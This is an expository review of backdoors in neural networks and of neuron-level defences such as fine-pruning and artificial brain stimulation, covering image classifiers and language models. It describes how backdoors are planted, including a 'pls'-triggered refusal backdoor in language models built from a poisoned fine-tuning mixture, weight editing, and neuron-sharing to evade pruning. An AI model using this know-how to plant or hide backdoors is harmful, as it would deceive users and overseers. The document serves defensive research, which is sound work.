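# Neuron stimulation and pruning as tests for backdoors in neural networks, from image classifiers to language models

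## Backdoors, neurons and what a neuron-level signature is

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a photo filter, a rare word, a phrase, a style of writing or the mention of a particular person. On clean inputs, those without the trigger, the model works about as well as an honestly trained one, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The threat exists because few people train their models from scratch. Most have a cloud provider do the training, or download a trained network and adapt it. Either way, a stranger has had control of the weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes.

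A defender can search for the trigger by trying inputs, or can examine the network's internals. A backdoored network must somehow recognise its trigger, and from 2017 on, researchers working with image classifiers reported that a small set of neurons, the network's smallest computing units, did this. If that is right, a defender could find and delete the compromised neurons without knowing the trigger. The idea is much less settled for language models, partly because "neuron" means something different there.

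### Planting a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the standard image example. They poisoned the training data of a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs by pasting a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs and labelling these copies as speed-limit signs. They then trained the network as usual, without changing its architecture. It averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for a version trained on clean data, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. "Speed limit" is the target label, the class that the backdoored network outputs when the trigger is present.

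The text version works the same way. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models, and in some of them the trigger is the word "pls". Asked how to inflate the popularity of one's online content artificially, such a model declines. With "pls" at the end of the same question, it gives advice. To plant this they fine-tuned the model (that is, trained a finished model further on a smaller dataset) on a mixture with three ingredients:

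- harmful requests containing "pls", paired with answers that comply
- the same requests without "pls", paired with refusals
- ordinary instructions with ordinary answers

The refusals matter as much as the poisoned examples. Without them, fine-tuning might simply teach the model to comply with everything, which any tester would notice. Including them makes the trigger word the only thing that separates compliance from refusal. The poisoned examples made up 10% of the data for most of these models, but that percentage may matter less than the number of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which used the same three ingredients, found that success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, so adding clean data does little to dilute their effect.

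The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, and clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model gets right. The yellow-square network has an ASR of 90.3% and a clean accuracy of 89.3%. Some backdoors are designed to cause any wrong answer rather than a single target label. For those, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines ASR as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs.

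A chat model may comply with some harmful requests even without a trigger, so ASR alone can be misleading. Hughes and colleagues therefore measured the compliance rate with and without the trigger. Their strongest refusal backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter model reached an ASR of 79%, but that model also complied with 45% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. In a 7-billion-parameter model the figures were 64% and 1%, so the trigger accounted for nearly all of the compliance despite the lower ASR.

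An attacker can also plant a backdoor by setting a network's weights by hand, a possibility Gu and colleagues already allowed for. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, describe neuron hijacking, which falls between data poisoning and setting weights by hand. The attacker picks some neurons inside a finished network, crafts a trigger that drives them to very large values, and retrains the network a little so that those values produce the target label. For language models, Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, identify poisoned fine-tuning and direct weight editing as the two main families of attack, and criticise many defences for covering only the first. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, showed that edits to fewer than ten neurons were enough to backdoor a language model.

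Where a backdoor sits in a network depends largely on how the attacker inserted it. An attacker who edits neurons directly chooses which ones hold the backdoor, so it is confined to those neurons. If the attacker poisons the training data instead, the location depends on training, which may concentrate the trigger detector in a few neurons or spread it over thousands. A test's success on edited neurons is therefore little evidence that it will work on poisoned models.

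### What counts as a neuron

In the simplest kind of network, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The output is called the neuron's activation. Image classifiers of the period mostly used the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with ReLU can therefore be off, meaning that its activation is exactly zero.

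Most image classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, where a "neuron" is usually a larger unit. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records the response at every position. One filter produces a whole map of responses, or channel, so researchers usually treat the channel as a single neuron. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg use "pruning a neuron" to mean removing one output channel from a layer. Treating channels as neurons keeps the search small. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, according to *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021).

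A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

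In this setting a neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP. Most current models use a gated MLP, a design from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Zeng and colleagues write it as a sum over its $N$ neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=W_{\text{down}}\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\big]=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n(h)\,d_n$$

$$a_n(h)=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_n\cdot h)\,(u_n\cdot h),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

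Here $h$ is the residual-stream vector at one position, after rescaling, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Neuron $n$ consists of three vectors: a gate vector $g_n$ and an up vector $u_n$, which are rows of the first two matrices, and an output vector $d_n$, which is a column of the third. The neuron takes the dot product of $h$ with $g_n$ and with $u_n$, applies SiLU to the first, and multiplies the two numbers to get its activation $a_n$. Each neuron contributes $a_n d_n$, and the layer adds the sum of these contributions to the residual stream. Pruning neuron $n$ means setting $a_n$ to zero, which removes its term from the sum and leaves that layer's other terms unchanged.

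For example, suppose $u_n\cdot h$ is 2. If the gate score $g_n\cdot h$ is 4, SiLU returns about 3.93 and the activation is about 7.9. If the gate score is −4, SiLU returns about −0.07 and the activation is about −0.14. A closed gate therefore leaves a small activation rather than exactly zero, so silence in such a neuron is a matter of degree. If the gate is open but $u_n\cdot h$ is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that the same neuron can push the residual stream in either of two opposite directions, depending on context.

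A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as a programming keyword and a French verb ending. Gerstner and Schütze cite the view of some researchers that the meaningful units in a language model are directions built from combinations of neurons, but the evidence on this is disputed. The worry for backdoor work is that a trigger detector may share its neurons with ordinary functions. Those neurons would then also be active on clean text, and deleting them would impair the ordinary functions somewhat.

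### The observation behind the idea

The case for examining neurons began with the traffic-sign network. Gu and colleagues compared the average activations in its last convolutional layer on clean images with those on triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger left the rest of the layer unchanged. They had also found first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger in a smaller network for handwritten digits, but the traffic-sign network had none. Their explanation is that signs, and therefore the trigger stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, and that the network may build its sticker detector over several layers.

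These are averages, and an average near zero can hide a neuron that fires strongly on one clean image in a thousand. But Gu and colleagues also multiplied the input weights of the three groups by a factor $k$, then adapted the network to Swedish traffic signs by retraining only its final layers. As $k$ went from 1 to 100, accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 30.8%, so the neurons help to cause the misbehaviour. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. If these neurons fired only on the trigger, clean accuracy should not have changed, so the separation was good but not perfect, at least after the network was adapted to the new signs.

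Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found the same pattern in two other backdoored networks, a face recognition network triggered by a pair of sunglasses and a spoken-digit recognition network triggered by a noise pattern. They interpret this to mean that the networks had spare capacity and that the backdoor had occupied neurons not needed for clean inputs.

### Four proposed signatures

Researchers have since proposed four properties that might mark out a compromised neuron.

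Inactivity on clean inputs is a signature that follows directly from the BadNets observation. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and suspects the dormant neurons, those with an average at or near zero. Fine-pruning is based on this test, which requires clean inputs but no knowledge of the trigger. Dormancy is weak evidence on its own, because networks without backdoors also have dormant neurons. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg found that the first neurons pruned in their experiments responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs.

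The stimulation work of Liu, Lee and colleagues relies on a different property, the ability of one neuron to force one output. The defender sets a neuron's activation by hand and observes the effect on the labels. A compromised neuron should raise the target label's score substantially, whatever the input image. This method also works without the trigger, and with as little as one clean image per label. However, it assumes that a single neuron is enough, while a backdoor might need several acting together. A benign neuron can also have the same effect if it represents a strong feature of a class, as an antler detector might for "deer". The method therefore also searches for an input pattern that produces the effect.

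Wu and Wang proposed unusual sensitivity to perturbation as a signature of backdoor neurons. They scale the weights and biases of a network's neurons up or down by small fractions, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Under the same limit on scaling, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of the errors were misclassifications as the target label, even though the images contained no trigger. They suggest that neurons that detect the trigger stay near zero on clean images, and that the right perturbation activates them. If so, sensitivity and inactivity on clean images partly reflect the same property, and the two signatures will tend to fail together, for instance when an attacker makes clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons. Measuring sensitivity requires a small set of clean data.

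What a defender would most like to know is how much each neuron's activation changes when the trigger appears. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, named this the trigger-activated change, and for channel $k$ they defined it as

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert F_k(x)-F_k(\delta(x))\big\rVert_2$$

where $D$ is a set of test images, $F_k(x)$ is the channel's output on image $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added. Anyone who can compute this already has the trigger. It is a researcher's yardstick, and Zheng and colleagues say plainly that a defender cannot use it.

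A defender without the trigger can measure silence, forcing power and sensitivity, but has to estimate the fourth quantity, the activation change, indirectly. Zheng and colleagues estimate it from the weights alone, using an upper bound on how strongly each channel can react to any change in the image. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets-style backdoor, channels with a high bound tended to have a large trigger-activated change. Li and colleagues, working on language models, search for a string that acts like the trigger and then record which neurons' activations it changes.

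The accuracy of these substitutes is contested. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores defenders compute without the trigger often agree poorly with the true activation change. The researchers were promoting a rival method, which gave them a reason to criticize existing scores, but the criticism is plausible because each substitute rests on a guess about how backdoors form, and different attacks need not share one mechanism. Even the true change only shows that a neuron's activation correlates with the trigger. A neuron can react strongly to a yellow square because it detects yellow, and have no part in making the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

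### Detection and repair

A defender may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, or may just want any backdoor gone. The first job is detection, and judging a detector requires honest models as well as backdoored ones, since a detector that flags everything never misses. Liu, Lee and colleagues used 177 backdoored models and 144 honest ones. (They also set aside a third job, spotting triggered inputs as they arrive, which usually takes it for granted that the model is compromised.)

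Natural weaknesses make backdoors harder to detect. When Hughes and colleagues tried random strings on one 4-billion-parameter model they had trained to label messages safe or unsafe, 97% of the strings changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". A defender who found one of these strings might have mistaken it for a backdoor trigger. The antler neuron, which is not part of a backdoor, poses the same problem in an image classifier.

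Repair means removing any backdoor while keeping clean accuracy, and it can succeed without anyone showing that a backdoor existed. A defender can rank neurons by one of the scores above, prune the highest-ranked first until clean accuracy has dropped by an agreed amount, and then deploy the network. The same procedure would also delete neurons from a network with no backdoor. It also doesn't show the defender whether the repair worked. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg point out that the ASR collapses only after a certain number of neurons have been pruned, and that a defender who does not know the backdoor cannot tell where that point lies. Published figures for ASR after repair come from experimenters who planted the trigger themselves.

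A method can also detect a backdoor without providing a way to remove it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared the weights of fine-tuned language models with those of the original model and looked for words that the early layers had become unusually sensitive to. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked candidate in the whole vocabulary was a piece of the real trigger phrase. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

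## Pruning neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs

The averages from the BadNets traffic-sign network suggested that a backdoor occupies neurons that clean inputs leave idle. If so, deleting those neurons should remove the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tried this in 2018, found that an attacker who expects pruning can get around it, and added fine-tuning on clean data. The combination, called fine-pruning, became a standard baseline, and was the third most popular in the 183 papers on backdoor defences that Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed in *SoK* (2025). Fine-pruning has performed much worse in other researchers' experiments than in the original ones.

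### The procedure

The defender needs the network and a set of correctly labelled clean inputs that the attacker has never seen. The pruning part has four steps:

1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on the clean inputs again.
3. Remove the next lowest, measure again, and carry on up the ranking.
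4. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold chosen beforehand.

This method ranks neurons by how dormant they are, without setting a cut-off between dormant and active ones. The defender prunes the most dormant neurons first, and how many they prune depends only on how much clean accuracy they are willing to lose.

Liu and colleagues found that pruning has roughly three phases. The defender first removes neurons that no input activates, which has no effect. The defender then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender begins to remove neurons that clean inputs use, and stops when clean accuracy drops.

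The defender can't see these phases, because clean accuracy stays about level through the first two. A network without a backdoor could easily give the same curve. Engineers were already pruning such networks to reduce computation, and had found that they could remove many neurons without much loss of accuracy. Fine-pruning therefore tries to remove a backdoor without detecting whether there is one. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) criticised it for assuming from the start that the model is infected.

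### Three backdoored networks

Liu and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks:

- **Faces.** A network called DeepID learned to recognise 1,283 people. The attackers' sunglasses, added to training pictures of 180 of them, made it identify any wearer as one chosen person. Clean accuracy was 97.8% and the ASR 100%.
- **Speech.** AlexNet, originally an image classifier, learned to recognise spoken digits from 3,000 clean recordings plus 300 with a noise pattern. The noise made it report the next digit up, so that a spoken 3 became a 4. Clean accuracy was 99% and the ASR 77%.
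- **Traffic signs.** A detector called Faster R-CNN learned to tell stop, speed-limit and warning signs apart. A Post-it note on the sign made it choose either of the two wrong classes. Clean accuracy was 85% and the ASR 99%, measured as the relative loss of accuracy.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network. They argued that later layers encode features sparsely, so removing a neuron there has more effect on the network's behaviour. They stopped once clean accuracy fell by more than 4%. By then the ASR had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

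The backdoor kept working until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, depending on the network, and then the ASR fell sharply. The speech network has 256 channels in that layer, so even the lower figure would mean deleting about 174 of them. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level when the ASR dropped, which suggests that these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

It also suggests that dormancy is an imprecise way to identify the compromised neurons. Wang and colleagues instead estimated the trigger by searching for the smallest patch that makes the network give every image the same label, then ranked neurons by how much that patch raised their activations. On four image classifiers with BadNets-style backdoors, they brought the ASR below 1% by pruning at most 8% of the last convolutional layer, and lost less than 0.8% of clean accuracy. One of the four was a DeepID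 network trained on the same collection of faces, though its trigger was a white square instead of sunglasses. The comparison is loose because the backdoors differ, but most of the neurons that a dormancy ranking removes before the backdoor fails are probably not part of it.

### Clean and triggered inputs can share neurons

Liu and colleagues then asked whether an attacker who expects this defence could make clean and backdoor behaviour depend on the same neurons. They built such versions of all three networks. In the traffic-sign network, clean and backdoor inputs now activated the same neurons, about 3% of the last convolutional layer. In the speech network, the figure was about 15%. Without any pruning, these networks were almost as accurate on clean inputs as the originals, and their backdoors worked almost as reliably. The ASR fell most in the traffic-sign network, from 99% to 90%.

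Pruning by dormancy failed on all three networks. In the face network, the backdoor stopped working only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% previously. In the traffic-sign network, pruning lowered clean accuracy while the ASR stayed high.

A backdoor therefore doesn't need dormant neurons, and Liu and colleagues give two reasons why. The trigger can suppress neurons that clean inputs normally activate. The backdoor can also depend on how strongly a neuron fires. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so a neuron might, for example, average 2 on clean images and 9 on triggered ones, and later layers could treat the two values quite differently. In both cases the neurons involved are active on clean inputs, so they rank among the last to be pruned.

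Networks without backdoors also have dormant neurons, so dormancy does not show that a neuron is compromised, and a compromised neuron need not be dormant. Compromised neurons may still often be dormant when the attacker makes no effort to hide them. In all three original networks, pruning by dormancy could remove backdoor neurons.

### Pruning first, then fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data seems an even simpler remedy, since networks tend to forget what further training doesn't reinforce. Dormant neurons are an exception, for a reason that follows from how training works. Training measures the network's error as a loss $L$ and changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which $L$ changes with that weight. For a ReLU neuron with input $x$, weights $w$, constant $b$ and activation $a$,

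$$a=\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,x & \text{if } w\cdot x+b>0\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } w\cdot x+b<0\end{cases}$$

If every clean input leaves the neuron off, the gradient for $w$ is always zero and $w$ never changes. The weights that carry $a$ to the next layer don't change either, because their gradients are multiples of $a$, which is zero. The trigger detector has no effect on clean accuracy, so fine-tuning on clean inputs leaves its weights intact.

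Fine-pruning does the two in sequence, which puts the attacker in a bind. If the backdoor sits in dormant neurons, pruning deletes them. If the attacker moves it into neurons that clean inputs also use, those neurons have nonzero gradients and fine-tuning can overwrite them. Fine-tuning also recovers some of the clean accuracy that pruning cost. Liu and colleagues report these results, in per cent, with clean accuracy first and ASR second:

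| Network | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces | shared neurons | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech | ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | shared neurons | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
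| Traffic signs | shared neurons | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

They also treat the choice of method as a game. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus ASR, and the attacker's is the negative of that. For the speech network the four outcomes follow directly from the table:

| Defender's choice | Ordinary backdoor | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
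| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

Fine-pruning is better for the defender in both columns, so the defender should choose it whatever the attacker does. An attacker who knows this picks the ordinary backdoor, which limits the defender to 0.968 instead of 0.986. Changing the weight on the ASR would hardly matter, because fine-pruning lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points compared with fine-tuning.

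This matrix contradicts their remark that an attacker who expects fine-tuning alone should use the ordinary backdoor. In the speech network, that attacker does better with shared neurons, which leave the defender with 0.468. The remark holds for traffic signs, where the same subtraction gives −0.064 for the ordinary backdoor and 0.453 for the shared one.

### How much of this is due to pruning

Fine-tuning alone removed both versions of the face network's backdoor, so that network's result, the cleanest in the table, is not evidence for pruning. It also counts against the gradient argument, which predicts that the ordinary version should have survived. One possible explanation is that a neuron with average activation near zero may still be active on some clean images, which would let fine-tuning change its weights. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so a neuron can receive different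 inputs even if its own weights stay frozen. If so, the gradient argument describes only a tendency, and its strength has to be measured in each network.

The evidence for pruning comes from the other two networks. For the ordinary speech backdoor, the attack success rate was 13% after pruning alone, 43.5% after fine-tuning alone, and 2% after both, so each step contributed. For ordinary traffic signs, the rates were 35%, 92% and 29%, so nearly all of the reduction came from pruning. When the backdoor shared neurons with clean inputs, fine-tuning alone left a rate of 52% in the speech network and 42% for traffic signs, while pruning first lowered these to 0% and 37%. The remaining 29% and 37% for traffic signs look high partly because any misclassification of a triggered sign counts as a success for the attacker.

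All three were convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and Liu and colleagues say they can't be sure the defence applies to other kinds. They also couldn't rule out a cleverer attack. Fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights, and the attacker might choose them so that training on clean data doesn't move them away from the backdoor. Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly destroy the backdoor, since with ever more noise fine-tuning becomes equivalent to training from scratch, but they leave open how much is needed.

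### Later tests

Wang and colleagues reported the first problem with fine-pruning within a year. When they tried it on a network that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes, the network's performance dropped rapidly. They also tested fine-tuning by itself, with one pass over a clean sample a tenth the size of the training set. The ASR stayed above 93% in all four of their BadNets-style classifiers. On the DeepID face network it fell only from 97.2% to 95.1%, where Liu and colleagues had reached 0%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the trigger was different and Liu and colleagues had trained until the network stopped improving. But they show that the 0% result doesn't hold for all face networks, or even for all networks with that architecture.

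In the same experiment, clean fine-tuning cut the ASR from 99.9% to 10.9% in one network and from 97.6% to 0% in another, both with triggers that the attackers had built around chosen neurons. Wang and colleagues think that resetting a few key neurons is enough to disable such a backdoor, whereas ordinary poisoning changes weights in every layer.

A much larger test followed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *BackdoorBench*, ran eight attacks against nine defences on four image datasets and five architectures, with five different shares of poisoned training data. For fine-pruning they gave the defender 5% of the training data, clean, and allowed pruning to cost up to 10% of clean accuracy. The supplementary material of *BackdoorBench* has the full results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With 10% of the training data poisoned, these were the ASRs, in per cent,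 for two of the architectures:

| Attack and trigger | ResNet-18: no defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | VGG-19: no defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small white square | 95.0 | 1.5 | 57.1 | 95.9 | 25.4 | 92.6 |
| Blended: faint cartoon over the whole image | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 94.4 | 99.1 |
| LC: patch, training labels left correct | 99.9 | 11.3 | 0.4 | 97.5 | 6.3 | 96.9 |
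| SIG: wave pattern, training labels left correct | 98.3 | 2.4 | 26.2 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| LF: smooth pattern without sharp edges | 99.3 | 78.4 | 99.0 | 93.9 | 62.8 | 91.8 |
| SSBA: different for each image | 97.9 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 91.9 | 46.3 | 89.7 |
| Input-aware: generated to suit each image | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 94.6 | 13.4 | 86.8 |
| WaNet: slight warping of the image | 89.7 | 17.1 | 1.1 | 88.9 | 30.0 | 73.4 |

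These results reverse the 2018 ranking. Fine-tuning alone left a lower ASR than fine-pruning in 13 of the 16 cases, including all eight on VGG-19, where fine-pruning mostly had almost no effect. The row for the plain white square is the strongest evidence against fine-pruning, because this is the kind of trigger that inspired the dormancy idea. After fine-pruning, it still worked on more than half of the triggered images on one architecture and nearly all of them on the other.

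Fine-pruning's three wins, all on ResNet-18, also disappear when the methods are compared by how many triggered images the repaired network classifies correctly. This measure matters because an image can escape the target label and still end up in another wrong class. In Wu and colleagues' results, fine-tuning alone did better by this measure in all 16 cases. Against LC, fine-pruning cut the ASR to 0.4%, but the network classified only 13% of triggered images correctly, compared with 60% after fine-tuning. Against the input-aware attack, the figures were 45% after fine-pruning and 91% after fine-tuning.

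Fine-pruning includes fine-tuning, so it is odd that it did worse than fine-tuning alone. The settings may be part of the reason. Against most of these attacks, fine-pruning left clean accuracy closer to its original value than fine-tuning did (91.31% against 89.96% for the white square on ResNet-18, from 91.32%), so the fine-tuning after pruning may have moved the weights less. Wu and colleagues deliberately used one group of settings for each method instead of searching for the best in every case. The table is therefore poor evidence that pruning itself does harm, but good evidence that fine-pruning often fails when it is set up once and applied to new attacks, as a real defender would have to use it.

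The share of poisoned data also matters. On ResNet-18, the ASR after fine-tuning or fine-pruning first rose as the attacker poisoned more of the data, then fell steeply. Wu and colleagues examined the LC attack and fine-tuning more closely. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, so fine-tuning had few errors to correct and changed the neurons' activations little. With 10% poisoned, the network classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the activations much more. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern in an enlarged *BackdoorBench*, which covers 11,492 pairings of attack and defence.

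This weakens the second half of the attacker's bind. Fine-tuning can overwrite neurons that are active on clean inputs, but only to the extent that clean inputs still produce errors. If the attacker's network already fits clean data very well, fine-tuning will change these neurons little, which is close to the possibility that Liu and colleagues had left open.

Pruning worked better in some later experiments. *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) reports that, on two large datasets, ImageNet and the celebrity faces of MS-Celeb-1M, BadNets backdoors failed once pruning had removed 30% of neurons, compared with 68% to 82% in the original experiments. The point at which a backdoor fails therefore varies widely between networks.

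*CatBack* (2025) includes a small test of fine-pruning on transformers, though not on language models. The paper presents an attack on models that classify rows of tables. The researchers pruned up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of two transformers, SAINT and FTT, and then fine-tuned for five passes over the data. In SAINT, clean accuracy recovered but the ASR stayed high. In FTT, the defence removed the backdoor from two-class tasks with fewer examples, but failed on a large dataset and on one with several classes. The researchers suspect that harder datasets involve more of the feed-forward neurons, leaving fewer idle ones for the ranking to identify. They had an incentive to show the defence failing because they were proposing the attack, but their explanation is plausible. If it is correct, fine-pruning would work less well on models that learn far more than one table.

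Fine-pruning also does little to remove weaknesses that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes trigger-like patterns that fool normally trained networks. After fine-pruning that lowered accuracy by less than 2%, one type of pattern worked exactly as well as before and another only slightly less well. Fine-pruning is only meant to remove injected behaviour, but the surviving patterns mean that a defender can't check the repair by searching the network for triggers afterwards. The search may well find some even if the planted backdoor is gone.

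In work on language models, Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors in neurons that had little measured effect on an AI agent's ordinary predictions. They acknowledge that this makes those neurons candidates for fine-pruning, but it remains to be tested whether a given pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

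## Artificial brain stimulation: testing one neuron at a time

Fine-pruning ranks neurons by how they behave on clean inputs, where a compromised neuron may look ordinary. Liu, Lee and colleagues instead set neurons to chosen values and see which labels this affects. They named their 2019 method artificial brain stimulation (ABS), after the old practice of passing an electric current through part of a living brain and observing the response. ABS is a detector that gives the defender a verdict on whether the network has a backdoor and an estimate of the trigger.

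### Three assumptions

ABS assumes that each target label has a single trigger, that this trigger works on any image, and that raising one neuron's activation is enough to raise the target label's output.

Liu and colleagues base the one-neuron assumption on how data poisoning works. A poisoned training set usually contains the same picture with and without the trigger. Only the trigger distinguishes the two copies, so training should make it a strong feature of the target label. They expect one neuron, or a small set, to represent that feature. This is a guess, and they acknowledge that it may fail for more advanced attacks. Stimulating neurons in groups would take little extra code but a far larger search, since the 4,810 neurons of a ResNet-18 form about 11.6 million pairs.

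One image per label can be enough because the trigger is assumed to work on any image. If the activations in one layer are treated as coordinates, each image is a point in a space. An ordinary label such as "deer" occupies a limited region of that space. The target label of a backdoor also occupies a long ridge that crosses the whole space, because the trigger has to produce that label whatever else is in the picture. A defender who starts from any image and keeps raising the compromised neuron's activation should therefore reach the ridge.

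### The neuron stimulation function

To test a neuron, ABS runs the network on a clean image and records all activations. It then holds every other neuron in the same layer at its recorded value and varies the chosen neuron's activation, $x$. The neuron stimulation function $Z_\ell(x)$ is the network's output score for label $\ell$ as a function of $x$. Each combination of neuron, image and label has its own function.

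Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two labels, "airplane" and "car". On a picture of an airplane, one neuron has an activation of 20 and the score for "car" is 0.1. When the neuron's activation rises to 70, the score for "car" rises to 1.2 and the network changes its answer to "car". They give no weights, but the following ones, invented for this purpose, reproduce their numbers. Suppose that the stimulated neuron feeds two ReLU neurons in the next layer, $\gamma$ and $\theta$, and that these determine the score:

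$$\gamma(x)=\max(0,\;x-60),\qquad \theta(x)=\max(0,\;x-70)$$

$$Z_{\text{car}}(x)=0.1+0.11\,\gamma(x)-0.22\,\theta(x)$$

The 60 and the 70 include whatever the other neurons in the stimulated layer contribute, which is constant because ABS holds them fixed. The score then changes as follows:

| Activation $x$ | 20 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "car" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

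The curve is flat up to 60, rises in a straight line to 70, and then falls in a straight line. It bends only where a ReLU neuron switches on. Another layer would add several such curves together, and their sum would still be straight between the bends. The layer would then apply ReLU again, which can add a new bend wherever the sum crosses zero. The stimulation function of a ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, however many layers follow.

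This makes an exact calculation possible in principle, because a list of the bends determines the whole curve, but there can be a very large number of bends. A layer of $N$ neurons can produce about $N$ bends, and the next layer can add about $N$ more in each of the resulting intervals, so the worst case after $k$ layers is on the order of $N^k$. Real networks have far fewer, but the exact calculation still took hours on a ResNet.

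ABS therefore samples the curve instead, by feeding different values of $x$ into the part of the network after the stimulated layer and recording the scores. It starts from the recorded activation and moves outwards in both directions until the slopes stop changing. If three neighbouring samples don't lie roughly on a line, it takes more samples between them. A narrow peak could still fall between samples, so ABS samples the curves of different labels at slightly different points. A peak missed on one curve may then show up as a bend on another, which leads ABS to take more samples there.

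In convolutional layers, ABS treats a whole channel as one neuron. Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023) point out in *AGNES* that the ABS code sets every position in the channel to the stimulation value. They object that no real image would activate a channel so strongly everywhere at once, so the test may exaggerate the channel's influence.

### Choosing the candidates

ABS next looks for neurons that raise one particular label, and do so on every image. For neuron $n$, label $\ell$ and image $i$, the elevation is the peak of the stimulation function minus the label's ordinary score. ABS takes the smallest elevation across all images that don't already belong to label $\ell$:

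$$E(n,\ell)=\min_{i:\;y_i\neq \ell}\Big[\max_x Z_\ell^{(n,i)}(x)-Z_\ell(i)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of image $i$ and $Z_\ell(i)$ is the score without stimulation. The neuron's rank then depends on the gap between its most elevated label, $\ell_1$, and its second most elevated, $\ell_2$:

$$s(n)=E(n,\ell_1)-E(n,\ell_2)$$

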